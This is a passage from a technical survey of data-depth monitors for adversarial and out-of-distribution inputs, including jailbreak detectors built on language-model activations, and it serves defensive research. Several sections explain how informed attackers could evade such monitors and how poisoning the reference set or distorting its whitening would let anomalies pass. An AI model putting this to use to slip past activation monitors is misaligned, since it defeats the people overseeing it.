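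On the same last-layer activations, depth had a false-alarm rate at least 15 points lower than Mahalanobis distance for both encoders. In the OOD experiments, by contrast, Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC on the last layer, but the depth function was different, since TRUSTED used IRW depth. Scarce data probably doesn't explain depth's advantage here, because every class had thousands of training texts for estimating the covariance.

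LAROUSSE's lead over Mahalanobis distance on the logits is much smaller. On BERT, the two have practically equal false-alarm rates, even though LAROUSSE has a higher AUROC. The false-alarm rate is measured at a threshold that catches 90% of attacks, so it depends on the attacks that are hardest to detect. LAROUSSE's rate of 32.1% means that, on average, a tenth of the adversarial texts lay deeper in the wrong class than about a third of normal texts lay in their predicted class.

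Depth worked nearly as well on logits as on 768 activations, even though a sentiment classifier has only two logits and an AG News classifier has four. Much of what depth detects may therefore be low confidence in the predicted label. This fits how the attacks work, because a search for the text most similar to the original should usually stop soon after the label changes. Colombo and colleagues did not compare depth with the highest class probability, which would be the obvious comparison.

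The choice of texts may also have made detection easier. Attacks succeed most easily on texts that are already close to the boundary, so the successful attacks may have started from texts with low depth. Comparing each adversarial text with its original would show how much of the difference in depth the attack caused.

### Datasets, attacks and clean texts

As in the OOD experiments, depth did best on film reviews. Averaged over both encoders and all attacks, the results for each dataset were as follows:

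| Dataset | LAROUSSE: AUROC | LAROUSSE: false alarms | Mahalanobis on logits: AUROC | Mahalanobis on logits: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 96.6% | 14.5% | 94.2% | 18.6% |
| SST-2 | 88.7% | 42.8% | 81.6% | 52.4% |
| AG News | 92.8% | 39.8% | 94.8% | 23.9% |

On AG News, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than depth and a false-alarm rate 16 points lower. It also did better than depth on question types in the OOD experiments. It is unclear whether the subject or the number of classes explains the difference between datasets, because the film-review datasets have only two classes and the others have more.

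LAROUSSE's false-alarm rate varied even more between attacks. With BERT, it ranged from 8% to 69%:

| Attack | What it changes | LAROUSSE: AUROC | LAROUSSE: false alarms | GPT-2: AUROC | GPT-2: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, adjusted | Words | 96.9% | 7.9% | 69.2% | 70.3% |
| TextFooler | Words | 93.3% | 18.3% | 80.2% | 48.6% |
| BAE | Words | 91.3% | 22.9% | 68.4% | 73.0% |
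| PWWS | Words | 91.3% | 28.6% | 77.9% | 53.7% |
| TextBugger | Characters | 94.6% | 32.7% | 82.8% | 46.7% |
| Kuleshov | Words | 91.9% | 47.0% | 74.2% | 65.1% |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 91.6% | 48.8% | 85.5% | 38.8% |
| IGA | Words | 90.1% | 60.9% | 80.8% | 53.5% |
| Pruthi | Characters (typos) | 85.8% | 68.9% | 67.7% | 74.2% |

The adjusted version of TextFooler has stricter rules for keeping the new text similar to the original. GPT-2 could hardly distinguish the texts it produced from ordinary text, but LAROUSSE detected them better than those from any other attack. This is the clearest evidence in the benchmark that a text can read normally and still have an unusual activation. The strict rules may also help LAROUSSE, if they let the attack succeed only on texts already close to the decision boundary.

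GPT-2 produced fewer false alarms than LAROUSSE on DeepWordBug and IGA, although its AUROC was lower on both. DeepWordBug scrambles characters, creating strings to which a language model assigns low probability even if the classifier's activation looks ordinary. On RoBERTa, GPT-2 still produced fewer false alarms for DeepWordBug, but not for IGA. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of scores.

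They also conclude that word attacks are harder to detect than character attacks. The figures for BERT don't support this: LAROUSSE's false-alarm rate averages 50% over the three character attacks and 31% over the six word attacks. The rates vary so widely within each group that the distinction does little to predict which attacks a monitor will miss.

The measured false-alarm rate also depends on the clean texts used in each test, which were determined by the random seed. On IMDB, the rate for the Kuleshov and Pruthi attacks varied by more than 30 points between seeds, while the AUROC was much more stable. A single test could therefore make the same monitor look either practical or unusable.

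### Newer detectors look across layers

LAROUSSE uses only the last layer, but an attack affects the layers unevenly. Colombo and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between clean and adversarial activations at each layer of the encoder. The last layers separated the two better than the first layers, and the best layer depended on the dataset. The Wasserstein distance also increases when activations get larger, so part of the difference between layers may come from the scale of their activations.

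Several detectors from 2025 use such differences between layers directly. *A Few Large Shifts* assumes that an adversarial change causes large shifts at only a few layers, and looks for the resulting inconsistencies. It needs only normal data to calibrate, and the paper reports state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with negligible extra computation. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* predicts the activations of deeper layers from those of early layers and flags inputs with large prediction errors.

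Comparing layers could reveal attacks that depth at the last layer misses. If an attack makes a model confidently classify a photo of a cat as a dog, the last-layer activation may lie near the centre of the dog class. But the early-layer activations change less and may still resemble those of a cat. This combination is rare in normal photos. Some of the depth functions for layer trajectories described earlier could in principle also detect this mismatch.

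Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, change the activations instead of the score. Their method, U-CAN, attaches small networks to several layers of a classifier and trains them to bring activations of the same class together and push different classes apart. This training uses only normal images and leaves the classifier unchanged. They tested U-CAN on three kinds of classifier, including a vision transformer, with four attacks, and report better detection than existing unsupervised methods. Unlike halfspace-mass depth, U-CAN requires training additional networks, which took up to 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 250 for the classifiers.

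Vision transformers use attention to determine how much each part of an image influences the others. In *PROTEGO*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial images draw the model's attention to different regions than normal images do, and they trained a detector to use this difference. Its AUROC exceeded 95% for each of six attacks. LAROUSSE's averages are lower, but the two detectors were tested against different attacks on different kinds of data.

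Mizrahi and colleagues compared U-CAN with feature squeezing, a nearest-neighbour method and a method based on support vector machines, but not with HAMPER. None of these four detectors appears to use a depth function. U-CAN's refined activations can serve as input to other detectors, so computing depth on them would be a simple way to test whether depth still improves detection.

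## Can an attacker who knows the monitor evade it?

An attacker who knows the monitor can probably evade it, although the published results on depth don't test this directly. The papers that introduced HAMPER and LAROUSSE argue that depth is safer than other scores because it gives an attacker no useful gradient. That makes an attack harder to compute but not impossible, and attackers who knew about similar detectors have evaded some of them completely. Depth offers firmer protection against bad data in the reference set, but this protection is stronger for the centre of the data than for individual scores.

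### The claim about gradients

An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs inputs to evade it. Many attacks rely on gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change a model's output. Mahalanobis distance has a gradient, but halfspace-mass depth, as HAMPER and LAROUSSE compute it, has no useful one. Picot and colleagues conclude that this makes HAMPER harder to attack directly with gradient-based methods. Colombo and colleagues make the stronger claim that it provides "security guarantees" against such attacks.

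The gradient is missing because the score is an average of stored shares, one for each random cut. If an activation moves without crossing a cut, its score doesn't change. Crossing one of LAROUSSE's 10,000 cuts changes the score by at most 0.0001. Over larger moves, these small jumps add up to an overall slope.

Chen and colleagues derive this slope in one dimension. If the cuts fall evenly over an interval of length L and F(x) is the share of the distribution below x, the depth that results from infinitely many cuts has slope

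(1 − 2F(x)) / L.

The slope is positive below the median, zero at the median and negative above it. Similarly, IRW depth with unlimited directions follows the smooth arctangent curve derived earlier for the standard normal cloud. The gradient is therefore missing only because the number of cuts or directions is finite. Adding more of either makes the score more accurate but also smoother.

The missing gradient matters even less for text, because words can't change by tiny amounts and the attacks in the STAKEOUT benchmark work by trial and error.

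### Tests with informed attackers

All nine attacks in STAKEOUT target the classifier, so LAROUSSE's results there don't measure how well it detects attacks by someone who knows the detector. The HAMPER paper's abstract also reports no result against an adaptive attacker.

The closest evidence comes from other detectors. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) tested a detector built on a random forest, which has no useful gradient either. An informed attacker got 16.5% of the adversarial images this detector had caught past it, compared with 25.7% for a Mahalanobis detector. The paper attributes part of the attacker's difficulty to the missing gradient, but the two detectors also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate that effect. The result suggests that a missing gradient may hinder an informed attacker but doesn't guarantee protection.

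*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes adversarial images that differ greatly from the originals but still get the original label from the classifier. A Mahalanobis detector caught all of them when the attacker ignored it and none when the attacker took it into account. A version with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist, but its threshold came from the same data used to fit it, and it flagged 77% of normal images outside that data. This result is relevant to depth because an activation with an ordinary Mahalanobis distance in a normally distributed cloud also has an ordinary affine-invariant IRW depth.

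More generally, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that thirteen published defences failed against adaptive attacks, although most of the papers proposing them had included adaptive tests.

Detectors can fail even when the attacker ignores them. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that work on already trained classifiers. The attacks targeted only the classifier, yet Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate. Two based on Mahalanobis distance had partial success. The table shows the AUROC for these two and two common alternatives, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

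| Detector | PGD | PGD on one patch | FGSM (a single step) | DeepFool (a minimal change) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.95% | 90% | 53% | 49% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 95% | 51% | 73% | 65% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56% | 48% | 68% | 58% |
| Highest class probability | 4% | 22% | 70% | 61% |

Against PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC of about 5% or less, so they almost always scored an attacked image as more normal than an ordinary one. Mahalanobis distance detected nearly all PGD images but did no better than chance against DeepFool. With 1,000 classes, many normal images may lie close to a boundary between classes, which would make DeepFool's small changes hard to detect.

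None of the 16 detectors uses a depth function other than Mahalanobis distance. Lorenz and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the resilience of Mahalanobis distance to its use of the covariance. If that explanation is right, unwhitened IRW depth may lack this resilience.

### What a guarantee would need

To guarantee that an attacker can't evade a depth monitor, one would have to prove three things:

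1. The score changes only by a limited amount when an activation moves a given distance.
2. An attacker's changes to the input can move the activation only a limited distance.
3. Harmful inputs have low depth to begin with.

A limit on how fast the score can change is the easiest of these to prove. In the standard normal cloud with 768 dimensions, IRW depth with unlimited directions changes by at most 1/(π√d), or 0.0115, for each unit an activation moves. Suppose the monitor flags depths of 0.24 or below, which includes about one normal input in 200. An anomaly at twice the typical distance from the mean has a depth of 0.148, so it stays flagged after any move shorter than 8 units. The nearest point with a depth of 0.24 is actually 26 units away, because depth changes more slowly far from the mean.

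This proof is harder with finitely many cuts because the score has no gradient and can jump, so the proof has to put an upper limit on how many cuts a move could cross. For a typical activation in this cloud, about 60% of LAROUSSE's cuts would lie within one unit. A one-unit move in a random direction crosses only about 1% of them, but a simple proof that allows for every nearby cut would give a limit too loose to be useful.

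It is much harder to limit how far inputs can move activations. If each of a network's 12 layers can at most double the distance between two inputs, together they could multiply it by up to 2¹², or 4,096. Changing every number in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 moves the image by 1.7 units, so the proven limit for the activation would be about 7,100 units. The monitor in the example can tolerate only 8. Real networks usually amplify changes far less, but a guarantee can only use the proven limit. Spectral normalisation can tighten that limit, but it has to be applied during training, and a depth monitor is meant to work on an existing model.

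For text, a guarantee would have to cover every acceptable rewording. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five substitutes, the sentence has 6²⁰ versions, or nearly four quadrillion.

Even a perfect limit on how much an attacker can change the depth score would not show that low depth indicates harm. If a harmful request produces an ordinary activation, the monitor misses it, and the limit would only ensure that the monitor also misses similar requests. According to Lorenz and colleagues, detecting adversarial examples is almost as hard as classifying them correctly, so a complete guarantee for the monitor may be almost as hard to get as one for the classifier it protects.

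Guarantees are possible when the attacker's options are limited. *More Is Never Less* (2026) studies attackers who can add features to a malicious program but can't remove any. It compares ordinary malware detectors with monotone ones, whose suspicion score can never fall when a program gains a feature. One attack evaded all but one of the ordinary baselines at least 95.7% of the time, while no attack evaded the monotone detectors. The guarantee says nothing about accuracy, however. On programs without attacks, the best monotone detector had an F1 score of only 38.4 out of 100. (The F1 score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

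Depth can't provide the same guarantee, because increasing one coordinate of an activation raises its depth on one side of the centre and lowers it on the other. There is also no obvious reason why an attacker would be limited to changing activations in one direction.

### Keeping the random directions secret

An operator could keep the monitor's random directions secret, but an attacker could still estimate the scores using other directions, because different sets give nearly the same scores. In the standard normal cloud, sampling 10,000 directions leaves an error of about 0.0014 in the IRW depth of a typical point. Two independent sets of that size would therefore typically give scores that differ by about 0.002, half the natural spread of scores among normal inputs.

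Using fewer directions would make the score harder for an attacker to predict, but also less reliable for detection. With only 100 directions, the disagreement would grow to about 0.02. In the earlier example of faint anomalies, however, the AUROC was 64% with 100 directions, compared with 90% with 10,000.

Keeping the reference data secret may not help much either. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, the informed attack also reduced detection to 0% for a second Mahalanobis detector fitted to separate data.

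Keeping the directions secret does prevent attacks that exploit the particular set chosen. The choice of set matters most when there are fewer directions than dimensions. With 1,000 projection directions in 4,096 dimensions, activations can change along at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any of the projections, so the score doesn't change. The monitor should therefore use at least as many directions as dimensions, and preferably several times as many.

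Drawing new directions for every input would prevent an attacker from learning a fixed set by trial and error. But the operator could no longer project and sort the reference set in advance, so in the earlier example with 1,000 directions, each input would take 7.7 billion multiplications instead of 768,000. The operator could reduce the computation by preparing a large collection of directions and using a random selection for each input. Random selection still leaves the average score unchanged.

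### Distributionally robust halfspace depth

Ivanovs and Mozharovskyi developed a version of halfspace depth for cases where the reference set doesn't match the true distribution. For each halfspace, they take the largest share that any distribution within a distance δ of the reference distribution puts in it. The depth is the smallest of these shares over all directions. They use the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

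For a finite reference set, this means moving the nearest outside points to the edge of the halfspace until the allowance runs out. Suppose the reference values are the whole numbers from 1 to 9 and δ = 0.5, so the total allowance is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. For a new value of 12, moving the 9 up to 12 uses 3 units. The remaining 1.5 units can move 0.375 of the 8, which is 4 units away. The depth is therefore (1 + 0.375)/9, or about 0.15.

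| New value | Halfspace depth | Robust depth, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.005 |

The robust version is continuous and stays positive outside the data, unlike ordinary halfspace depth on a finite set, so 12 and 100 no longer have the same depth. The robust version approaches ordinary halfspace depth as δ shrinks to zero.

Robust depth accounts for errors in the reference distribution, but it also limits the depth an attacker can reach by moving an activation. Moving an activation by δ has the same effect on its halfspace depth as moving every reference point by δ in the opposite direction, which robust depth already allows for. So no activation within δ of a given point can have a halfspace depth above the robust depth at that point. If that robust depth is below the alarm threshold, a monitor that uses ordinary halfspace depth will flag every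 activation within δ of the point.

This provides the first part of a guarantee, but the score it covers is of little use in high dimensions, where almost every normal activation has a halfspace depth of 0. Using robust depth itself as the score would avoid these ties at 0. With δ = 1 in the 768-dimensional cloud, a typical activation has a robust depth of about 0.039, and one at twice the distance has about 0.019. But computing these values still requires finding the worst direction, which random search does badly in so many dimensions. Ivanovs and Mozharovskyi also call finding the right δ problematic. Their method doesn't limit how far inputs can move activations or connect depth with harm.

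### Bad data in the reference set

An attacker might also influence the reference set, for example if the operator builds it from user traffic. Abusive or corrupted inputs can have the same effect if they are mistakenly included as normal examples.

The breakdown point measures an estimate's resistance to such data. Chen and colleagues use David Donoho and Miriam Gasko's 1992 definition, which involves adding bad points to a set of n good ones. If m is the smallest number of bad points that can move the estimate arbitrarily far, the breakdown point is m/(n + m), the bad points' share of the combined set.

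The numbers from 1 to 9 have a mean of 5 and a median of 5. Adding bad values of 1,000 has the following effect:

| Bad values added | Share of all values | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10% | 104.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 31% | 311.2 | 7 |
| 8 | 47% | 473.2 | 9 |
| 9 | 50% | 502.5 | 504.5 |

If the single bad value were a million instead of 1,000, the mean would move much further, but the median would stay within the good data until half of all values were bad. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as the data set grows, and the median's is 1/2. For one-dimensional data, the deepest points under halfspace depth and halfspace-mass depth are both medians, so they also have a breakdown point of 1/2.

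In higher dimensions, the halfspace-mass median tolerates more bad data than the halfspace median, the deepest point under halfspace depth. Chen and colleagues put the halfspace median's breakdown point between 1/(d + 1) and 1/3 in d dimensions. The lower end offers little protection for activations. In 768 dimensions it is 0.13%, so about 13 bad activations for every 10,000 good ones could be enough to corrupt the median. The halfspace-mass median's breakdown point stays close to 1/2 in any number of dimensions.

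Chen and colleagues prove this by projecting the data onto one direction at a time. If there are n good points and n − 1 bad ones, the good points form a majority, so the median of the projected data always lies within their range. One-dimensional halfspace-mass depth is greatest at the median and decreases away from it. If the deepest point were extremely far from the good data, moving it closer would raise its depth in practically every direction, so it could not have been the deepest point.

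### How contamination affected detection

Chen and colleagues first tested the effect of contamination on an artificial data set with a sparse cluster of normal points, a few anomalies near it and a dense cluster of anomalies to one side. They computed the depths from all the points. Halfspace-mass depth separated the dense cluster of anomalies from the normal points perfectly. Halfspace depth gave many of these anomalies scores as high as those of normal points, because its contours stretched towards them. This distortion disappeared when Chen and colleagues used only the normal points as reference data. Both methods missed some anomalies near the normal cluster.

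They also computed the depths from contaminated data on nine benchmark data sets. Halfspace-mass depth had the higher AUROC on seven of them. The five not yet discussed have between 3 and 36 dimensions:

| Data set | Share of anomalies | Halfspace-mass depth | Halfspace depth | Average-distance depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Http | 0.4% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Covertype | 1.0% | 87% | 92% | 87% |
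| Shuttle | 7.2% | 99% | 92% | 99% |
| Mulcross | 10.0% | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Satellite | 31.6% | 61% | 57% | 62% |

The depth based on average distance also has a breakdown point of 1/2 and did equally well, but it was much slower. On Http, which has more than half a million points, it took over two hours, while halfspace-mass depth took less than a minute.

Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage over halfspace depth to robustness. The benchmark results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of robustness, because they include no comparison with clean reference data. On Covertype, the more robust depth wasn't the better detector. On Satellite, every method did poorly even though the share of anomalies was well below 1/2.

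### Why a robust centre is not enough

The breakdown point describes only how far the centre can move. A monitor scores individual inputs, and bad data can change those scores while barely moving the centre. In the earlier example of the numbers from 1 to 9, adding two bad values at 12 moves the median only from 5 to 6. But a new input at 12 now has a halfspace depth of 2/11, up from 0, so the monitor would rate it as more normal than the legitimate value 1, which has a depth of 1/11.

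The same thing can happen in the 768-dimensional cloud. An anomaly at twice the typical distance from the mean normally has an IRW depth of 0.15. If the reference set contains bad activations clustered tightly around the anomaly, about half of them lie beyond it in any direction, which raises its depth. It reaches the threshold of 0.24 once the bad activations make up about 26% of the reference set. An anomaly only 10% further out than normal inputs reaches the threshold when they make up about 2%, or 15 texts in a class with 750 reference texts.

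Whitening introduces another weakness. Affine-invariant IRW depth averages tail shares, which one extreme activation can hardly change, but it first rescales the data with a covariance matrix that the same activation can greatly distort. Suppose a reference set contains 10,000 activations from a standard normal distribution and one bad activation 1,000 units from the mean. The bad activation raises the estimated standard deviation in its direction from 1 to about 10, so the monitor would treat a ten-unit deviation in that direction as if it were only one unit.

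## How should the alarm threshold be set?

An operator should set the threshold by ranking each new input against held-out normal inputs, because a depth value has no fixed meaning. Conformal p-values do this and keep the false-alarm rate near a chosen target as long as normal use stays the same. But they don't guarantee detection. When real anomalies are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate means almost every alarm is false.

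### From depth to rank

The same depth can be common in one layer and rare in another. In the standard normal cloud, about one normal input in four has an IRW depth of 0.24 or less with 50 dimensions, about one in 200 with 768, and about three in a billion with 4,096. A threshold copied from one model to another could therefore produce constant alarms or none at all.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a way to put any score on a common scale. The operator sets aside n normal inputs as a calibration set and computes their depths. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

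p(x) = (1 + the number of calibration inputs at least as shallow as x) / (n + 1).

The monitor raises an alarm if the input's p-value, p(x), is at or below the target false-alarm rate. For example, if 4 of 999 calibration inputs are at least as shallow as the new one, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005, so a monitor with a 1% target flags it.

If the new input is exchangeable with the n calibration inputs, every order of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. Without ties in depth, the new input is then equally likely to take any place in the depth ranking. With 999 calibration inputs, its chance of being among the ten shallowest of the 1,000 is therefore exactly 1%. This holds for any depth function and any distribution.

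The calibration inputs need to be separate from the reference set. Suppose an operator uses 10,000 reference activations to whiten the 768-dimensional cloud, then sets the threshold at the 1st percentile of those same activations' depths. The estimated covariance fits these activations better than new ones, so about 27% of new normal inputs would fall below the threshold. Calibrating on the model's training data can cause a similar problem. In *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) calibrated on training images in their main benchmark to match earlier work, and acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. Their detection results changed little when they used held-out images instead.

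Detectors such as TRUSTED score an input within its predicted class, so the operator should also group calibration inputs by predicted class. If they are grouped by true class, a misclassified normal input is compared with inputs from a class it doesn't belong to. Haroush and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate can then be as high as the target rate times the classifier's accuracy, plus the classifier's error rate. With 95% accuracy and a 1% target, this limit is almost 6%.

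### What the guarantee leaves out

The false-alarm rate equals the target only on average over possible calibration sets. An operator has just one set, and the rate with that set may be higher or lower. Bates and colleagues show that this rate follows a beta distribution. For a 1% target, it lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of calibration sets with 999 inputs, and between 0.8% and 1.2% for 90% of those with 9,999. They also give stricter p-values that keep the false-alarm rate at or below the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the stricter version raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the monitor catches fewer anomalies.

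Conformal calibration limits false alarms on normal inputs but doesn't guarantee detection, so a perfectly calibrated monitor can miss every anomaly. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested several scores on language model activations, with conformal thresholds. Mahalanobis distance flagged about 5% of new sentences from the same source as the calibration data. But when the normal inputs were newsgroup posts and the anomalies came from MNLI, it flagged none of the anomalies, despite an AUROC of 84%. This can happen if the anomalies look more unusual than 84% of normal inputs but less unusual than the other 16%.

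Ties at zero can also prevent alarms. In hundreds of dimensions, halfspace depth is 0 for nearly every activation. If all n calibration inputs have depth 0, a new input with depth 0 has a p-value of (1 + n)/(n + 1) = 1, so the monitor never raises an alarm. If only 30% of the calibration inputs have depth 0, no p-value can be below 0.30. Bates and colleagues note that the false-alarm guarantee still holds when there are ties, but a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies it. Breaking ties at random would restore the 1% alarm rate, but the monitor would flag tied anomalies no more often than tied normal inputs.

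### When anomalies are rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, ten of which are true anomalies, and the monitor catches 95% of them. It then raises 9.5 correct alarms a day on average. The number of false alarms depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% (TRUSTED's average in 2022) | 154,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
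| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | about half |

If a person needs one minute to review an alarm, 10,000 alarms take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour workdays. At a rate of 15.4%, the same service would need more than 300 full-time reviewers.

A false-alarm rate of 0.001% would keep the workload manageable, but it is hard to calibrate. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the monitor can't raise an alarm at this target with fewer than 99,999 calibration inputs. It needs about ten million to keep the actual rate typically within 10% of the target. The scores would also have to separate normal and anomalous inputs almost perfectly. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of anomalies requires an AUROC of 99.7% at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 99.998% at a rate of 0.001%.

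Current activation monitors fall far short of this. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that use a language model's activations or gradients to find jailbreaks. One of them, MTK, resembles a depth monitor in some ways. At each layer, it ranks stored harmless and malicious prompts by their distance from the new prompt, then uses an isolation forest to judge whether the resulting layer trajectory is unusual. With thresholds calibrated on prompts from real users, its average results over twelve kinds of attack were as follows:

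| Model | AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% target | Attacks caught, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 93.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 96.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 94.3% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 91.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

None of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on any model at the 1% target, even though the attackers weren't trying to evade them. At such rates, alarms are better suited to triggering an automatic check that takes little compute than to alerting a person.

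### Several layers or tokens at once

Checking more layers gives a monitor more chances to catch an anomaly, but also to raise a false alarm. If a monitor tests 12 independent layers, each with a 1% false alarm rate, it flags 11.4% of normal inputs. Layers are usually correlated, which lowers this figure by an unknown amount.

Several formulas combine the p-values of K layers into one:

- The Bonferroni method multiplies the smallest p-value by K.
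- The doubled mean is twice the average p-value.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the k-th by K/k, and takes the smallest result.
- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values and compares the sum with its distribution for independent tests.

The Bonferroni method and the doubled mean are valid however the layers depend on one another. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) explains that Benjamini–Hochberg needs a correction because scores computed from the same input can depend on one another in any way. For K layers, the correction multiplies the result by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is 1.83 for three layers and 3.10 for twelve. The paper also adds a safety factor so that the guarantee is very likely to hold for the particular calibration set in use.

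The best formula depends on how many layers reveal the anomaly, as two inputs tested at three layers show:

| Method | One odd layer: 0.004, 0.40, 0.60 | Three slightly odd layers: 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.012 | 0.06 |
| Doubled mean | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, corrected | 0.022 | 0.037 |
| Fisher, assuming independence | 0.03 | 0.0007 |

Fisher's method gives by far the smallest p-value for the second input, but only because it assumes the layers' p-values are independent. If the three layers always had identical p-values, they would provide no more evidence than one layer, and the correct combined p-value would be 0.02.

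Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, applied such formulas to three layers of two medical language models. Their score was the share of a layer's neurons they had to switch off before the model's answer changed. The false-alarm rate stayed below the target at every threshold tested on an eye-care model, but exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds on a mental-health model. Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), in *p-DkNN*, chose the doubled mean because they expected strong dependence between layers. In their method, however, a small p-value is a reason to accept a class, not to raise an alarm.

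A simpler solution is to combine the layers by any method and then calibrate the result. The operator computes the combined score for every calibration input and ranks each new input's score against these. The calibration scores already reflect the dependence between layers, so no correction is needed. Haroush and colleagues do this with Fisher's method. In their main benchmark, combining all layers of an image classifier caught 96.4% of OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 64.7% for the best single layer they tried.

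Magesh and colleagues showed why using several scores helps. They combined 11 scores from a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, including Mahalanobis distances from five layers. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the combination caught 97.0% to 98.0% of images from each of four OOD datasets, compared with 82.8% to 91.0% for Mahalanobis distance on the second-to-last layer alone. The fourth layer was the most useful for detecting house numbers, while other layers were better for the other three datasets.

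Testing every token separately causes the same problem on a larger scale. If each of 500 independent tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm, more than 99% of normal answers will trigger at least one. The operator can instead score each answer by its lowest token depth and calibrate the threshold on whole answers of similar length. Requiring several low-depth tokens in a row before an alarm allows a less strict threshold at the same false-alarm rate. But in experiments with trained activation classifiers, *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) found that this didn't make the first alarm come any earlier, because the monitor has to wait for the required number of consecutive tokens.

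### Testing batches for gradual drift

Some changes are too small to see in one input but clear in a hundred. In 1993, Regina Liu and Kesar Singh proposed a test for such changes that uses depth ranks. The rank of a new input is the share of normal inputs that are at least as shallow, which is nearly the same as its conformal p-value. If nothing has changed, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. Zuo and He (2006), in *On the limiting distributions of multivariate depth-based rank sum statistics*, proved that under general conditions, the average is approximately normally distributed with standard error

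√( (1/m + 1/n) / 12 ),

where m is the number of normal inputs used for comparison and n is the number of new ones. With 100 new inputs and a large m, the standard error is about 0.03. An average rank of 0.40 is then about 3.5 standard errors below 0.5, which would happen by chance about three times in 10,000. With only 100 normal inputs for comparison, the standard error rises to 0.04 and the same average is much weaker evidence.

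For example, suppose every coordinate in the 768-dimensional cloud becomes 1% more variable. IRW depth with 10,000 directions can hardly distinguish a single new input from an old one, with an AUROC of about 60%. But the new inputs' average rank is one minus this AUROC, or 0.40, compared with 0.50 if nothing had changed, so a batch of 100 is usually enough to detect the change.

The individual test can catch rare anomalies that the batch test misses. In a batch of a million inputs, ten with a rank of 0 lower the average rank by only 0.000005, far less than its standard error of 0.0003. Operators therefore need the individual test for rare anomalies and the batch test for drift.

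An average below 0.5 means the new inputs have moved away from the centre or spread out, and one above 0.5 means they have bunched up around it. If some inputs move outwards and others inwards, the two effects can cancel out. More generally, *Nonparametric multivariate rank tests and their unbiasedness* (2012) notes that the test is biased, so it can detect some changes less often than it raises false alarms.

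The formula also assumes many more reference inputs than dimensions. In the earlier example with 10,000 whitened activations, ranking new inputs against the reference set itself would give an average of about 0.14 even if nothing had changed. Ranking them against a separate calibration set avoids this. The right threshold also depends on batch size. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a drift monitor for AI agents that compared averages over 100 inputs with a threshold derived from larger, less noisy groups. It flagged normal batches about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

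*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that daily tests at a 5% level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, and the expected number is about 18. Li and colleagues avoid this with a running total that starts at 1 and remains valid however often one checks it. For an expected alarm rate of 1% and a suspected rate of 5%, each flagged input multiplies the total by 0.05/0.01 = 5, and each unflagged input multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. If the true alarm rate is 1% or less, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the rate rises to 5%, the total typically reaches 100 after about 110 inputs.

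### When normal use changes

All these guarantees require new normal inputs to resemble the calibration set, and in practice they often don't. Tehabsim and colleagues first calibrated their detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. On prompts from real users, MTK's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. At a million requests a day, that is 116,000 to 272,000 false alarms instead of 50,000. The size of the calibration set didn't explain the difference, because calibrating on equally small samples of real prompts gave fewer false alarms.

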